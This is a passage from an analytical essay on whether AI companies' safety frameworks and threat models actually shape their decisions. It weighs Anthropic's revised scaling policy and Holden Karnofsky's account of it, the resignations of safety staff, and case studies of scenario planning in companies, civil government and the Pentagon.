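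Anthropic could instead have kept strict consequences and left the ruling to someone with nothing to lose from it. Airline pilots can similarly report danger without fear of reprisals, while unsafe aircraft still stay on the ground. Karnofsky favours outside review, but calls it high-stakes and experimental. A bad judgement would be hard to rebut in public because much of the evidence is secret. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews.

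These are real obstacles, and he concedes that the policy should ideally have required outside review at a lower level of capability. He says the level is higher partly because the team ran out of time to refine it.

European rules may preserve a version of the old commitment. Karnofsky wrote that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. A commenter pointed to the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. As written, that is stricter than version 3.0, but the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and that decision could face the same pressure Karnofsky describes.

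### Was the pause ever a promise?

One critic of version 3.0 of the RSP wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The critic had been asking about a different supposed promise, that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI capabilities. Employees called that promise vague at best, but said that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that the critic should hold the company to it.

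The policy's text supports both sides. Anthropic made the commitment in the main body, qualified it in the footnote about rivals, and kept the power to amend the whole document with its board's approval. Karnofsky's earlier essay on if-then commitments likewise includes a promise that "we will delay AI deployment and/or development" if necessary and, later, a suggested escape clause for cases where a developer without such commitments is close to building more capable models.

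Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. The escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal supports his memory. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

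Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly little detail about who promised what, and who relied on it. He had mostly seen a single quotation, whose author says critics have misrepresented it. The dozen conversations the critic reports are anonymous hearsay, but they fit what Karnofsky concedes about the general impression.

The two sides also disagree about what a commitment is. One defender argued that the policy had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later rewrite those conditions was a separate matter. The critic answered that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. The events of February 2026 support the critic. But a promise that a company can amend still constrains it somewhat. By Karnofsky's account, changing this one took a year of hard work, and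 the company lost trust as a result.

Karnofsky goes further than most critics. He does not believe that any frontier company will unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like this. If he is right, no threat analysis could have changed the decision to keep building, as the mixed hypothesis predicts. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra six months later is a partial counterexample, though it was short and an accident helped cause it.

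Karnofsky says the work on jailbreaks, the policy's main success, got done because leaders supported a public goal and missing it would have been embarrassing. The critic's account suggests that many employees believed the company would have to stop if it failed. If that belief motivated some of the work, the policy guided people partly because they trusted a promise that Karnofsky, who was advising on the policy, did not expect any company to keep. The roadmap will have to rely on embarrassment and performance reviews, and Karnofsky admits that it may be weaker.

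### How far to trust Karnofsky

Karnofsky has a strong interest in Anthropic's reputation because he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. One critic was astonished that people had written so much about the new policy without mentioning how much money the couple stood to make from a stock market listing. Karnofsky's claim that the policy produced better safeguards also reflects well on his own work.

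Admissions against interest deserve more weight, but they are rare because regulators and rivals can quote them. Karnofsky's admission of pressure is only partly against his interest. It casts doubt on Anthropic's past rulings, which a loyal employee would prefer to avoid, but it is also his main argument for the change he was defending, so he had a reason to make the old policy look harmful. Outsiders also cannot check how strong the pressure was.

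His more incidental remarks are harder to explain by self-interest. He volunteered that the security work may have had the wrong priorities, that he had helped choose goals that turned out to be unreachable, and that companies cannot be left to manage these risks by themselves. A critic wished he had put the last point somewhere more prominent than two-thirds of the way through a long document.

Hindsight may also have affected Karnofsky's account of the goals of 2023. He gave it after most hope of a regulated pause had gone, when it was convenient to remember that a voluntary pause had never been central. METR's original proposal gives his account some support, but it also described a policy of stopping development if tests found dangers that a company could not contain. His account of 2025 is more reliable because he was describing his main job only months later.

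### Two people who left

AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

The announcement spread widely, and within days the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. They were responding to alarm about AI in general, not to any charge about how Anthropic uses its threat models. Coxon's stated reason for leaving is also weak evidence about how Anthropic uses them. A researcher at a company that followed its framework exactly could still fear extinction if the framework allowed too much risk.

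David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. A week after the essay, he told NPR that the company's culture was "broken", according to *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

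Robinson complained about haste. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and said they try to make good choices, so he probably wasn't accusing them of writing assessments to justify decisions already made. But haste can have a similar effect. If the next launch is always close, the people assessing a model have little time to look for reasons to stop the launch, and even an honest report may miss problems they didn't have time to find.

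He also thinks that new rules would not be enough, and wants AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning used at nuclear power plants. Karnofsky, who stayed at a rival company and is far more hopeful, also thinks a policy's effect depends mostly on having people who take it seriously. If a company adopted a policy only to look good, he expects it would drop the policy as soon as it became burdensome. Their agreement is a reason not to judge a company by its framework's wording alone.

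OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. None of this addresses whether the people who write its safety reports have enough time.

People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample of staff, because contented colleagues seldom write essays about their work. Robinson and Coxon gave up their jobs, which is good evidence that they meant what they said, but sincere people can misjudge a company. Robinson also wrote after the Hugging Face accident, which he cited and which may have changed how he saw earlier launches.

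Constantin reported that, in the week his essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because the model had failed its safety tests. Failing a safety test is different from crossing a capability threshold, and cancelling one version gives up less than skipping a generation of models. But a company that used its tests only to justify launches would have found a way to pass this model.

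## Case studies of scenario planning in business and civil government

AI companies have let few outsiders watch them plan, but firms in other industries have let researchers interview their directors, run a planning exercise with them and see what they did afterwards. Many of the resulting studies concern scenario planning, in which people describe several possible futures and test a plan against each.

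Suppose a company wants to build a factory because it expects demand to keep growing. Scenario planners usually pick the two forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, such as economic growth and regulation, and combine two possible outcomes for each to get four futures. They don't judge which future is most likely, but ask whether the factory would still make sense in each, and call a plan robust if it does fairly well in all of them. They also hope managers will voice doubts about the boss's forecast more freely when everyone has agreed to discuss several futures.

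### The Shell story

Researchers at RAND developed scenario planning in the 1950s for military use. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, attributes the first documented business use to Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners included Pierre Wack. In the usual account, Wack's team described a future in which oil-producing countries forced up prices, so Shell's managers reacted faster than their rivals when this happened in 1973.

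The Shell story is widely known but less well documented. Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, call Shell's benefits "much cited" and add that the company is still successful and still uses scenarios, but this doesn't show that scenarios caused its success. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies, found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims made about scenarios, and noted that people often cite a few classic corporate stories as proof.

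Only one of the 52 studies measured the effect of scenario planning on organisations' performance. It found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital, but successful firms may have more time and money for planning. The review found no study that checked afterwards whether organisations that used scenarios had chosen more robust strategies.

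### Managers who could see no way out

In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) described a failed scenario planning exercise they had run. They warned that popular management books made such techniques seem certain to work, because hardly anyone had written up the failures.

The client, "Beta Co", was a large corporation whose main product was under threat from new technology. Nine senior managers gave interviews before the exercise. They knew the strategy was failing, and one said that if nothing changed, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". But they were afraid to change it, because they had little experience in other businesses and their latest experiment had gone badly.

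Hodgkinson and Wright explained the failure with a theory of stressful decisions that the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. In the theory, managers who face a threat respond according to their answers to four questions:

1. Is it risky to carry on as before? If not, they carry on and feel little stress.
2. Is it risky to change? If not, they change, again with little stress.
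3. If both are risky, is there a realistic hope of finding something better? If not, the stress becomes severe, and they relieve it by avoiding the decision.
4. If there is hope, is there time to look for it? If not, they search in a panic. If there is, they search carefully and use what they find.

Managers avoid a decision by postponing it, passing it to someone else, or bolstering, which is Janis and Mann's term for exaggerating the merits of what they are already doing. Beta Co's managers did all three. One said there was "no real rush to adapt", another that the decision belonged to the board, and a third that customers' reluctance to change suppliers would prolong the life of the old product. Avoidance makes people feel better, so they stop looking for information that might upset them and, according to the theory, don't notice themselves doing it.

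The scenario exercise brought the stress back. The managers concluded that new technology would certainly replace their main product, but none of their alternative strategies worked across the scenarios, so the company continued as before. Hodgkinson and Wright thought that the chief executive had made the avoidance worse.

In *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues later compared Beta Co with a successful case. "CBC Co", a Glasgow whisky bottler, wanted to bottle 25% more. During the workshops, an outsider challenged its managers' assumptions, and they realised that CBC was carrying other companies' risks by paying for large stocks of empty bottles and labels and rearranging production whenever a customer ordered at short notice. They had thought of this flexibility as CBC's main advantage. They proposed that CBC manage the supply chain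 for its whole parent group, and eighteen months later a director confirmed that it did.

Wright and colleagues classified quotations from interviews held before each exercise and found one of the three kinds of avoidance in 33% of those from Beta Co and 13% of those from CBC. They argued that CBC's managers had not yet recognised a dilemma and so had no defences to overcome. If so, scenario planning works best for managers who aren't yet worried and may not work for those who need it most.

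Two cases can't establish this, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the companies also differed in leadership and power. They sorted the quotations by their own judgement, presumably knowing how each exercise had ended. Some statements they classed as passing the buck may have been accurate, since CBC could not make some decisions without its parent company. They defined "success" as managers rethinking their strategy, not as higher profits.

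### How much to expand, but not whether

"Alpha-a" made electronic units that control engines. O'Keefe and Wright, in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, report that in January 2005 its parent company planned to raise more than $34 million to expand production from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000. Most of the data in the prospectus came from Alpha-a's biggest customer, which changed its own forecast seven times in seven months. The prospectus also predicted that Alpha-a would control 87% of the world market.

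The company failed to raise the money, so the board decided to sell the group's most profitable division. The scenario exercise began that August, after the company had decided to expand, and the directors were to consider only how large the expansion should be.

O'Keefe and Wright interviewed six directors, and all but the chief executive described the expansion as risky. In October they circulated a 22-page report of anonymous quotations so that each director could see that others had doubts too, but the directors did not act together. Four of the six, including the chief executive, dropped out of the exercise. The other two helped build four scenarios, in which the expansion looked fragile and other options looked better, but the chief executive did not change course.

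By January 2006, two of the directors had left the company and two had effectively been demoted. Both directors who stayed with the exercise were among these four, though O'Keefe and Wright do not say that staying with it was the reason.

The biggest customer then refused to sign a contract and said it wanted no more units. Alpha-a halted the expansion, losing about $7 million in deposits on equipment, and the chief executive resigned. This doesn't prove that the scenarios were right, because they were built around economic growth and European legislation, while the plan failed because one customer left. The company had the warning it needed before anyone built a scenario, because the directors had warned about that customer in their interviews and the finance director had called the company "a one trick pony".

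O'Keefe and Wright found all three kinds of avoidance at Alpha-a too, but concluded that unconscious defences could not explain why nothing changed, since everyone had read the objections. They thought that directors had avoided drawing attention to themselves because they feared for their jobs during a reorganisation, and that the exercise might have continued if they had felt secure.

### Scenarios in government

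Companies have someone in charge of the decision, but the European Environment Agency found that scenario exercises in government often have no single client, because several departments share a problem and have different aims. Scenarios also can't stop a government from thinking short-term. At a Dutch planning institute, staff interpreted the two forces behind their scenarios in three contradictory ways, and the project went ahead without resolving the contradictions.

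The agency's review also describes workshops at a Californian water agency where managers changed their views on how to respond to climate change. This is evidence that the managers learned from the workshops, but not that the water agency made a different decision as a result.

*Scenario planning in public policy* (Volkery and Ribeiro, 2009) addresses the same problem of use, impact and institutional context. Volkery and Ribeiro had both overseen the agency's review. That review suggests that scenarios have more effect when policymakers help to build them and when the scenarios suit the routines of the organisation using them. It also reports a proposal for independent watchdogs to monitor how governments respond to long-range forecasts.

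The European Environment Agency (2011) studied 12 member states and reported several successful uses of long-term methods in environmental policy. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, 2019) describes scenario studies as relatively well established in Dutch policymaking, including in water management.

Leaders may also reject scenarios and later adopt the ideas in them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic.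 At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre's traditional assumptions.

But in later discussions, people took up one of the rejected ideas, that the centre could link NASA with commercial and international partners. New alliances and a chief technologist's post eventually followed. Someone who judged the exercise by the retreat alone would have called it useless. A researcher with more than thirty years inside NASA led the study, so the research team had unusual access, but the study is also partly an insider's account of how ideas influenced colleagues.

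### Scenarios that legitimise a policy

There is less direct evidence that governments use scenarios to justify policies they have already chosen. The best-documented case that Cairns and Wright cite concerns town planning in Denmark rather than scenarios. Bent Flyvbjerg followed one planning programme for more than a decade through its records and interviews with those involved. He found that people presented their arguments as rational when power had shaped what happened, and that they justified decisions after making them.

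In *Opening and closing the future*, Rickards, Ison and colleagues (2014) apply a similar suspicion to scenarios for adapting to climate change. They argue that political and economic interests try to open up some futures and close down others. For example, a government that wanted a new motorway could commission four scenarios that all assumed growing traffic. Even if each scenario were honest, the set would favour the motorway. The paper introduces a collection of research from the Australian state of Victoria and is more an argument than a case study.

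*Scenario planning as communicative action* examines how close scenario exercises for Scotland's livestock industry came to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a discussion in which participants can argue as equals and only the better argument should prevail. An exercise that fell short of this ideal could give a policy legitimacy it hadn't earned, but that wouldn't show that anyone had chosen the policy beforehand.

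Cairns and Wright also cite a review of 23 projects that involved local people in building scenarios. Only two showed effects lasting more than a year. That is discouraging, but it does not show that the other projects served to justify decisions after the fact.

### When the rules require scenarios

Companies have a clearer reason to produce analysis for show when a regulator demands it. Chermack and colleagues summarise research by Wade and others on 24 large Australian companies in six industries exposed to climate change. Many treated climate scenarios, which Australia is making part of mandatory reporting, as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most gave little detail about how they built their scenarios, what they assumed or how the results informed strategy. The scenarios used such different temperatures and data that investors could hardly compare them, and a company could pick one that suited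 it.

Some of the companies did show concrete changes in their investments, business models or risk management. Wade and colleagues worked from public reports, so other companies may have made changes without reporting them. The researchers also noticed that some companies hired consultants to do the work, which may have limited what their own managers learned.

California's SB 53 may run into the same problem because, like the Australian rules, it leaves the choice of method to the companies. Wade and colleagues recommend clearer standards for methods, data and reporting. For AI companies, that could mean a common baseline for marginal risk, so that outsiders could compare different companies' claims of "significant help".

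### The ghost scenario

Every strategy rests on assumptions about the future, even if nobody has written them down. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call the future in which a company's present investments would make sense its "ghost scenario". In Alpha-a's ghost scenario, its biggest customer kept buying.

Ramirez and colleagues advise planners to first find the "ghost scenario", the assumptions about the future that a business is already making, and then build scenarios that contradict it. Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviewed its senior managers and listed 15 assumptions they agreed the business was making. The managers had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, but one of the scenarios described a climate in which the crops Fazer depends on did badly and its countermeasures failed. Unum, a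 British insurer that sells benefits to employers, drew its assumptions from a survey of executives and other company records. It then tested what would happen if AI displaced many of the workers it insures.

The article reports better discussions at both companies but no cancelled investment. Two of its four authors work for the companies. Fazer also learned that managers easily put scenarios aside unless scenario work is part of the company's normal strategy process.

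### How the labs compare

Like Alpha-a, the AI companies chose their strategy before they did the analysis, and the analysis mostly covers the conditions for going ahead. The people who do the analysis also answer to those who are responsible for the strategy, as OpenAI's internal safety group does. Staff in that position can be honest and still have reason to keep quiet, as Alpha-a's directors did.

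But scenarios don't commit a company to anything. Alpha-a's directors could read the objections and drop out, and no rule required the chief executive to answer them. If the company had promised not to order equipment until its biggest customer signed a contract, and had kept that promise, it would have saved the $7 million. The chief executive could have abandoned the promise, but the directors would have seen it happen. An AI company's capability threshold works like this promise, and because the threshold is public, outsiders can also see when the company changes it.

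Fixed consequences also have a drawback. In Holden Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's staff worked urgently on ASL-3 but felt pressure to declare models below the higher thresholds. They could see a way to meet the ASL-3 standard but not the later ones. Janis and Mann's theory helps to explain this difference, because it predicts avoidance in people who think both of their options are dangerous and see no third.

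The theory is easy to apply too broadly, however. Someone could describe Anthropic's appeal for regulation as passing the buck, and its belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier as bolstering. But if only governments can slow every developer at once, the appeal is correct, just as CBC's managers were right that some decisions belonged to their parent company.

Alpha-a is also relevant to Karnofsky's argument that risk assessments become more honest when an unwelcome finding has no fixed consequence. Its directors spoke frankly in anonymous interviews about a plan that no rule could stop, but their frankness changed nothing. Anthropic's new risk reports could likewise be candid without affecting what the company builds.

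The frameworks also cover fewer futures than a set of scenarios would. A threshold describes one route to harm, and the lab checks whether a model has made it possible. The closest thing to scenarios in Anthropic's current policy is a pair of conditions for delaying a model, which depend on what Anthropic's competitors can do. Neither condition covers a world in which Anthropic's own presence is speeding up the race.

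The companies' ghost scenarios mostly lie outside their frameworks. When the government action Anthropic had hoped for did not come, the company changed its commitments but kept its plan to stay at the frontier. It could still list the assumptions behind that plan and say what evidence would count against each. For example, rivals moving up their releases to match Anthropic's might count against the belief that its presence makes the world safer.

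## Case studies of scenario planning in the Pentagon

Until 2002, the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each used their own scenarios, threat assessments and computer models to work out what they needed and to justify it. A service that wanted more ships could study a war in which ships mattered most. In 2002, the Department of Defense began building a single set of scenarios for all of them, so that they would at least base their claims on the same assumptions.

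The fullest account of what happened next is Michael Fitzsimmons's *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), published by the U.S. Army War College. Fitzsimmons had worked on the process, first-hand, on the Secretary of Defense's staff and as a consultant to it. He also drew on documents and on interviews and comments from more than a dozen current and former officials. He could not describe the scenarios in detail because they are classified. He wanted to reform the process rather than abolish it, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

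### One set of scenarios for everyone

The founders also complained that planners under the old system relied on a single pair of wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and that senior leaders knew little about the scenarios behind the studies they received. The new process was supposed to cover many more kinds of conflict and have leaders choose and approve the scenarios.

The Secretary's policy office wrote each scenario, including the enemy's goals, US goals and the main assumptions. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, then worked out how US forces would fight and which units they would need. Finally, the Secretary's analytic office turned the scenario and the plan into detailed data that anyone in the department could use in war games and computer simulations.

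The scenarios' assumptions soon caused trouble because nobody could prove how likely a scenario was. Almost any detail was open to dispute, from whether the United States would send combat troops to a continent to how much parking space an ally would offer at a commercial airport. Managers insisted the scenarios were "just starting points for analysis", but Fitzsimmons writes that people fought over the assumptions as if they were final. In practice they often were, because the department put so much effort into scenarios and data that it had little left for testing different assumptions. The services complained that the scenarios constrained them, while the managers suspected the services of padding the lists of forces.

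The need for agreement also made the scenarios cautious. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, each got part of it. Planners could not use a swarm of drones, even when it looked like the best way to hit a target, because current doctrine did not cover swarms. In 2005 the policy office stopped listing alternative values for the main assumptions because studies rarely used them. Some participants saw this as giving up, because the scenarios were meant to deal with uncertainty.

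### The analytic office withdraws

In 2011 Christine Fox, who ran the Secretary's analytic office, announced that it would stop producing the detailed data. She also disbanded the team that used the scenarios to study whole military campaigns. She wanted the staff for other work, and she was concerned that the models had become so complicated that even the modellers did not fully understand the results. Fitzsimmons also reports a widespread belief that the services used the analysis as "a convenient means to justify the programmatic priorities already held", instead of to work out what those priorities should be.

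He reports what people believed and gives no example of a study that a service had skewed in its own favour. But Fox contributed to his research, so he probably describes her office's concerns accurately. The belief is also plausible, because a service that can no longer choose its scenario can still choose among hundreds of values inside a model. Even in *Scenarios*, a favourable study of American and British practice, Neill, Hinkle and Morgan (2016) concede that a common set will "mitigate, but not eliminate" attempts to pick scenarios that favour a predetermined result.

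Fox's withdrawal didn't solve the problem either. Much of the analysis returned to the services' own staffs, who had done it before 2002. After the 2014 defence review, a senior Navy analyst complained that the department too often based big decisions on separate studies that did not cover all the services, "if analysis is used at all". In 2017 the Joint Staff disbanded its own scenario team, and one official told Fitzsimmons that the process had "completely unraveled".

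### The 2012 strategic guidance

The process had its best chance to influence a major decision in 2011. In April President Obama told the department to save another $400 billion over ten years, and in August Congress passed a law that required slightly more. The department had to decide which missions it could still afford and what forces those missions needed. It had recently built scenarios for this kind of question. They described three possible futures, each with a different combination of conflicts over about a decade, and included data on how commanders would divide their forces if several conflicts happened at once.

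The Joint Staff's force planners and Fox's analysts produced competing studies for Defense Secretary Robert Gates. Both offices had helped create the scenarios, but neither used them, preferring existing war plans and data from current operations. Editors then cut every mention of the scenario process from the planning guidance that Gates's successor, Leon Panetta, issued that year.

In the autumn the policy office, which favoured the scenarios, began co-leading a new review, but this made little difference. Many regional commanders doubted that the scenarios were valid. Some leaders wanted to discuss hypothetical wars of their own, and the full set was too complicated for meetings of a couple of dozen people. The review ended with a tabletop war game whose details came from several sources. By then it was November, and the budget was due. Fitzsimmons judges that the scenarios had "not much"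 influence on that budget or on the strategic guidance published in January 2012.

The leaders mostly ignored the scenarios, so the scenarios neither guided this decision nor justified it. The leaders did use analysis of existing war plans, so some kind of threat analysis may still have influenced them. Fitzsimmons relied mainly on his own observations for this episode, though other participants commented on his account.

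His explanation is that a defense secretary spends much of each week on current operations and war plans, and sees scenarios about the distant future only a few times a year. Staff sent Gates three of the scenario documents to sign between the summer of 2010 and the spring of 2011, and his deputy signed all three. The memoirs of Gates, Panetta and Donald Rumsfeld, under whom the process began, do not mention it. Memoirs leave out a lot of office procedure, but at least one of these would probably have mentioned a process that had changed a major decision.

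### What formal analysis did for defense secretaries

Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, had earlier tried to control the services through analysis. He hired civilian analysts to compare the costs and effects of different weapons and introduced a system that tied plans to budgets. If formal analysis gives a leader more control, McNamara should have won more arguments than other secretaries.

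Fitzsimmons reports two studies that compared McNamara with other secretaries of defense. Laurence Lynn and Richard Smith (1982) compared him with Melvin Laird, who served under President Nixon and managed the department very differently. Arnold Kanter (1979) compared him with President Eisenhower's secretaries. Both studies found that McNamara's methods had given him neither more nor less power than the others had.

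Lynn and Smith found that McNamara and Laird each achieved limited influence over weapons by involving themselves or their deputies in individual projects. No management system could do this for them, because there was too much technical detail and the services were too inflexible. Lynn and Smith advised secretaries of defense to choose a few major goals and pursue them with determination.

Kanter thought a defence secretary's bargaining power depended partly on the president's military doctrine. Eisenhower's doctrine relied on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than large armies, so a general who wanted more conventional forces had to argue against the whole doctrine. Kennedy replaced it with "flexible response", which called for forces able to meet many kinds of Soviet challenge. Every service could then say its favourite programme added flexibility, so McNamara's staff had to argue against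 each programme separately.

Both studies measured a secretary's power over the services, but not whether analysis improved the decisions. They also compared only a few secretaries, who served different presidents in different circumstances.

Something similar to what Kanter described seems to have happened after the Cold War. The founders of the joint process wanted more scenarios to prepare for uncertainty, but each new scenario also gave someone another reason to keep a programme. Gunzinger (2013), in *Shaping America's Future Military*, argues that the four defence reviews between 1997 and 2010 kept adding missions to the existing scenarios, which allowed the services to justify programmes they already had. Gunzinger, who had helped to run one of those reviews, thinks real wars and budget cuts caused the most significant changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense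 Review 2010* (2010) likewise found that the 2010 review described the world quite differently from reviews before 2006, but anticipated "only minimal changes in force structure" through 2015.

### Did two wars set the size of the force?

For most of the 1990s, the Defense Department held that its forces had to be able to win two regional wars at nearly the same time. The usual examples were wars with Iraq and North Korea.

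*Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty* (Troxell, 1997) argues that this standard determined the size of the force. Troxell, an Army colonel, had been a force planner for the department. Under its plans, one regional war would need five Army divisions, and the 1993 review kept ten on active duty. He argues that a country able to fight only one war would invite a second enemy to attack once its forces were busy. He counts 22 occasions between 1946 and 1991 when the United States used or deployed forces in nearly simultaneous crises. In 1994, the United States had to send forces to Kuwait to deter Saddam Hussein while it was reinforcing South Korea.

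The two-war requirement explains the number of aircraft carriers less well. Fighting two wars would take eight to ten carrier groups, but the 1993 review kept 12 carriers, counting one in reserve. Something else must have affected that number, probably the Navy's routine patrols overseas.

*The Development of the Base Force, 1989-1992*, an official history (Jaffe, 1993), gives evidence that the size of the force came before the strategy. In October 1988, budget analysts on the Joint Staff began a confidential study of possible cuts because they expected defence spending to fall by about 25% in real terms over five years. Their first version assumed no change in strategy. The second, finished a year later, assumed that regional conflicts would replace a war with the Soviet Union as the main concern. Colin Powell, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the second version turned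 into a briefing for the president in about two weeks, and strategists supplied what Jaffe calls a "strategic underpinning".

Even Troxell reports that the strategists' job was to validate a force the budget staff had already validated. In April 1991, after the president had approved the cuts, Powell said, "I'm running out of demons." Over the next year or so, planners worked out the requirement for two wars.

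The same history also contains evidence for the other view. Strategists had been arguing for more attention to regional wars since 1987, before the budget study began. They worked out what forces the new strategy needed, the budget analysts worked out what cuts the money required, and the two groups reached "essentially the same recommendations". The two methods may have confirmed each other, or the strategists may have known what answer they were supposed to reach. The work did change some numbers. Powell had first suggested an active Army of 525,000, but the briefing recommended 630,000 by 1994.

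Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary, also started with a budget. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he and Clinton announced cuts before studying their effects. The first analysis in his 1993 review called for a larger force than the budget would cover. He therefore proposed a force that could win one war while only holding the enemy back in a second, but after critics attacked this, he returned to planning to win both. An analysis written only to justify the budget would have recommended a force the budget could cover. In 1995 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that his plan was still about $47 billion short, though the administration later added some money.

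The strongest evidence against Troxell's view is that the same standard, being able to fight two nearly simultaneous regional conflicts, supported forces of three different sizes. Powell wrote in his autobiography that his force was meant to meet that standard. Aspin's conventional forces were 10–15% smaller than Powell's. The 1997 review reaffirmed the standard but cut active personnel by another 6%, from 1.45 million to 1.36 million, to stay under a spending cap.

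Both cuts matched budgets that the administration had set in advance. Money seems to have determined the approximate size of the force, while the scenarios influenced what was in it and gave the services an argument against deeper cuts. Defenders can reply that fewer troops could do the same job because Iraq and North Korea were growing weaker and American weapons more accurate, which may explain some of the reduction. *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen, 2018) describes such reviews as political documents as much as analytical ones.

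### Why analysis is not strategy

Fitzsimmons interprets the Pentagon's experience using a more general explanation from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994). Mintzberg argued that analysis breaks a problem into parts, whereas making a strategy means combining many considerations into one course of action. Formal planning relies on the assumption that a coherent strategy will emerge if people divide strategy-making into steps and carry them out in order. Mintzberg called this assumption "patently false".

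As a question gets bigger, analysts have to combine more data and make more subjective judgements, so their methods help less. Mintzberg also thought that analytical people are keen to compare the available options and give less attention to defining the problem and inventing new options, so their conclusions tend to favour the status quo. He wanted leaders to combine analysis with intuition.

If Mintzberg is right, leaders who set aside a formal study may have better reasons than prejudice or politics. But an executive's intuition can also be an unexamined preference, and Mintzberg offers outsiders no way to tell the difference.

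The argument suggests that working carefully through five steps from threat to safeguard will not answer whether an AI company should be building frontier models, so somebody has to raise that question separately.

### Where scenarios did help

Fitzsimmons thinks the joint process worked best for narrower decisions, such as what a particular system must be able to do and which of several designs would do it most cheaply. These decisions need detailed data and fixed assumptions, which the process supplied well. Leaders deciding on strategy, however, need to consider many possibilities in little detail and change the assumptions as they talk. He recommends separate processes for the two kinds of decision. He also credits the joint process with building expertise and working relationships across the services, but he doesn't name any weapon or unit that it changed.

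Troxell reports that every two years in the 1990s, the Army examined missions from regional wars to peacekeeping to decide what support units it needed. One of these reviews led it to adjust its units for opening ports, transport, air defence and communications. The Army was changing the mix of units within a force whose overall size others had set, as the mixed hypothesis would predict.

Other assessments of the joint process are more favourable. Neill and colleagues, who were advising a South Korean defence institute on how to use scenarios, wrote in 2016 that American leaders had championed them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the events of 2011. The research organisation RAND studied the process for the Army. In *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (2019), Mazarr, Best and colleagues judged that it was not "broken" and gave leaders significant insight. But they also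 found that it responded slowly to changes in the world, relied on inflexible assumptions and tended to settle on a single "approved solution".

### Labs and defence planners

Like the military services before 2002, each AI company now writes its own threat models and chooses its own baseline for marginal risk. The Pentagon's experience suggests that a common set of threat models would work best for narrow questions, such as how much a model helps novices with a particular laboratory task. It would be much less likely to settle whether a company should train its next model.

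Someone would also have to control the assumptions. The military services all answer to the Secretary of Defense, yet they agreed on scenarios only by compromising. Nobody has comparable authority over rival AI companies. If the companies negotiated a common set of scenarios, they might include only the threats that none of them found inconvenient.

The labs' arrangement is better in one respect, since no rule required Gates's analysts to use the joint scenarios or explain why they hadn't. A safety framework requires the company to make a decision about a model before releasing it, so the analysis at least reaches the people who decide. For example, Anthropic's chief executive took part in that decision for Claude Opus 4.6.

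Kanter's point about bargaining power also applies to the labs. Under the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4, anyone at Anthropic who wanted to avoid stronger safeguards had to prove that the model didn't need them. A policy that requires a company only to describe the risk and explain why the benefits justify it is closer to flexible response, because a company can make that argument for almost any release.

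Defence planners also face reviewers they did not choose. In *Bottom-Up Review* (1995), Congress's auditors at GAO questioned the two-war standard's assumptions that troops on other missions could redeploy to a major war, that enough transport would be available, and that National Guard brigades could deploy. The report came out 15 months after Aspin's review, but Congress could still act on it because it votes on the defence budget every year. METR's review of Opus 4.6 also came after the decision, but METR, unlike Congress, had nothing to withhold if it disagreed. The auditors under the White House accord will check whether a company's controls work, but will not question its assumptions as GAO did.

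A military service gets more money if the enemy looks dangerous, while an AI company can release a model more easily if the model looks safe. Alarming scenarios from a service therefore deserve suspicion, whereas a lab's alarming findings about its own model usually deserve some credit. But a dangerous model can also impress customers and investors.

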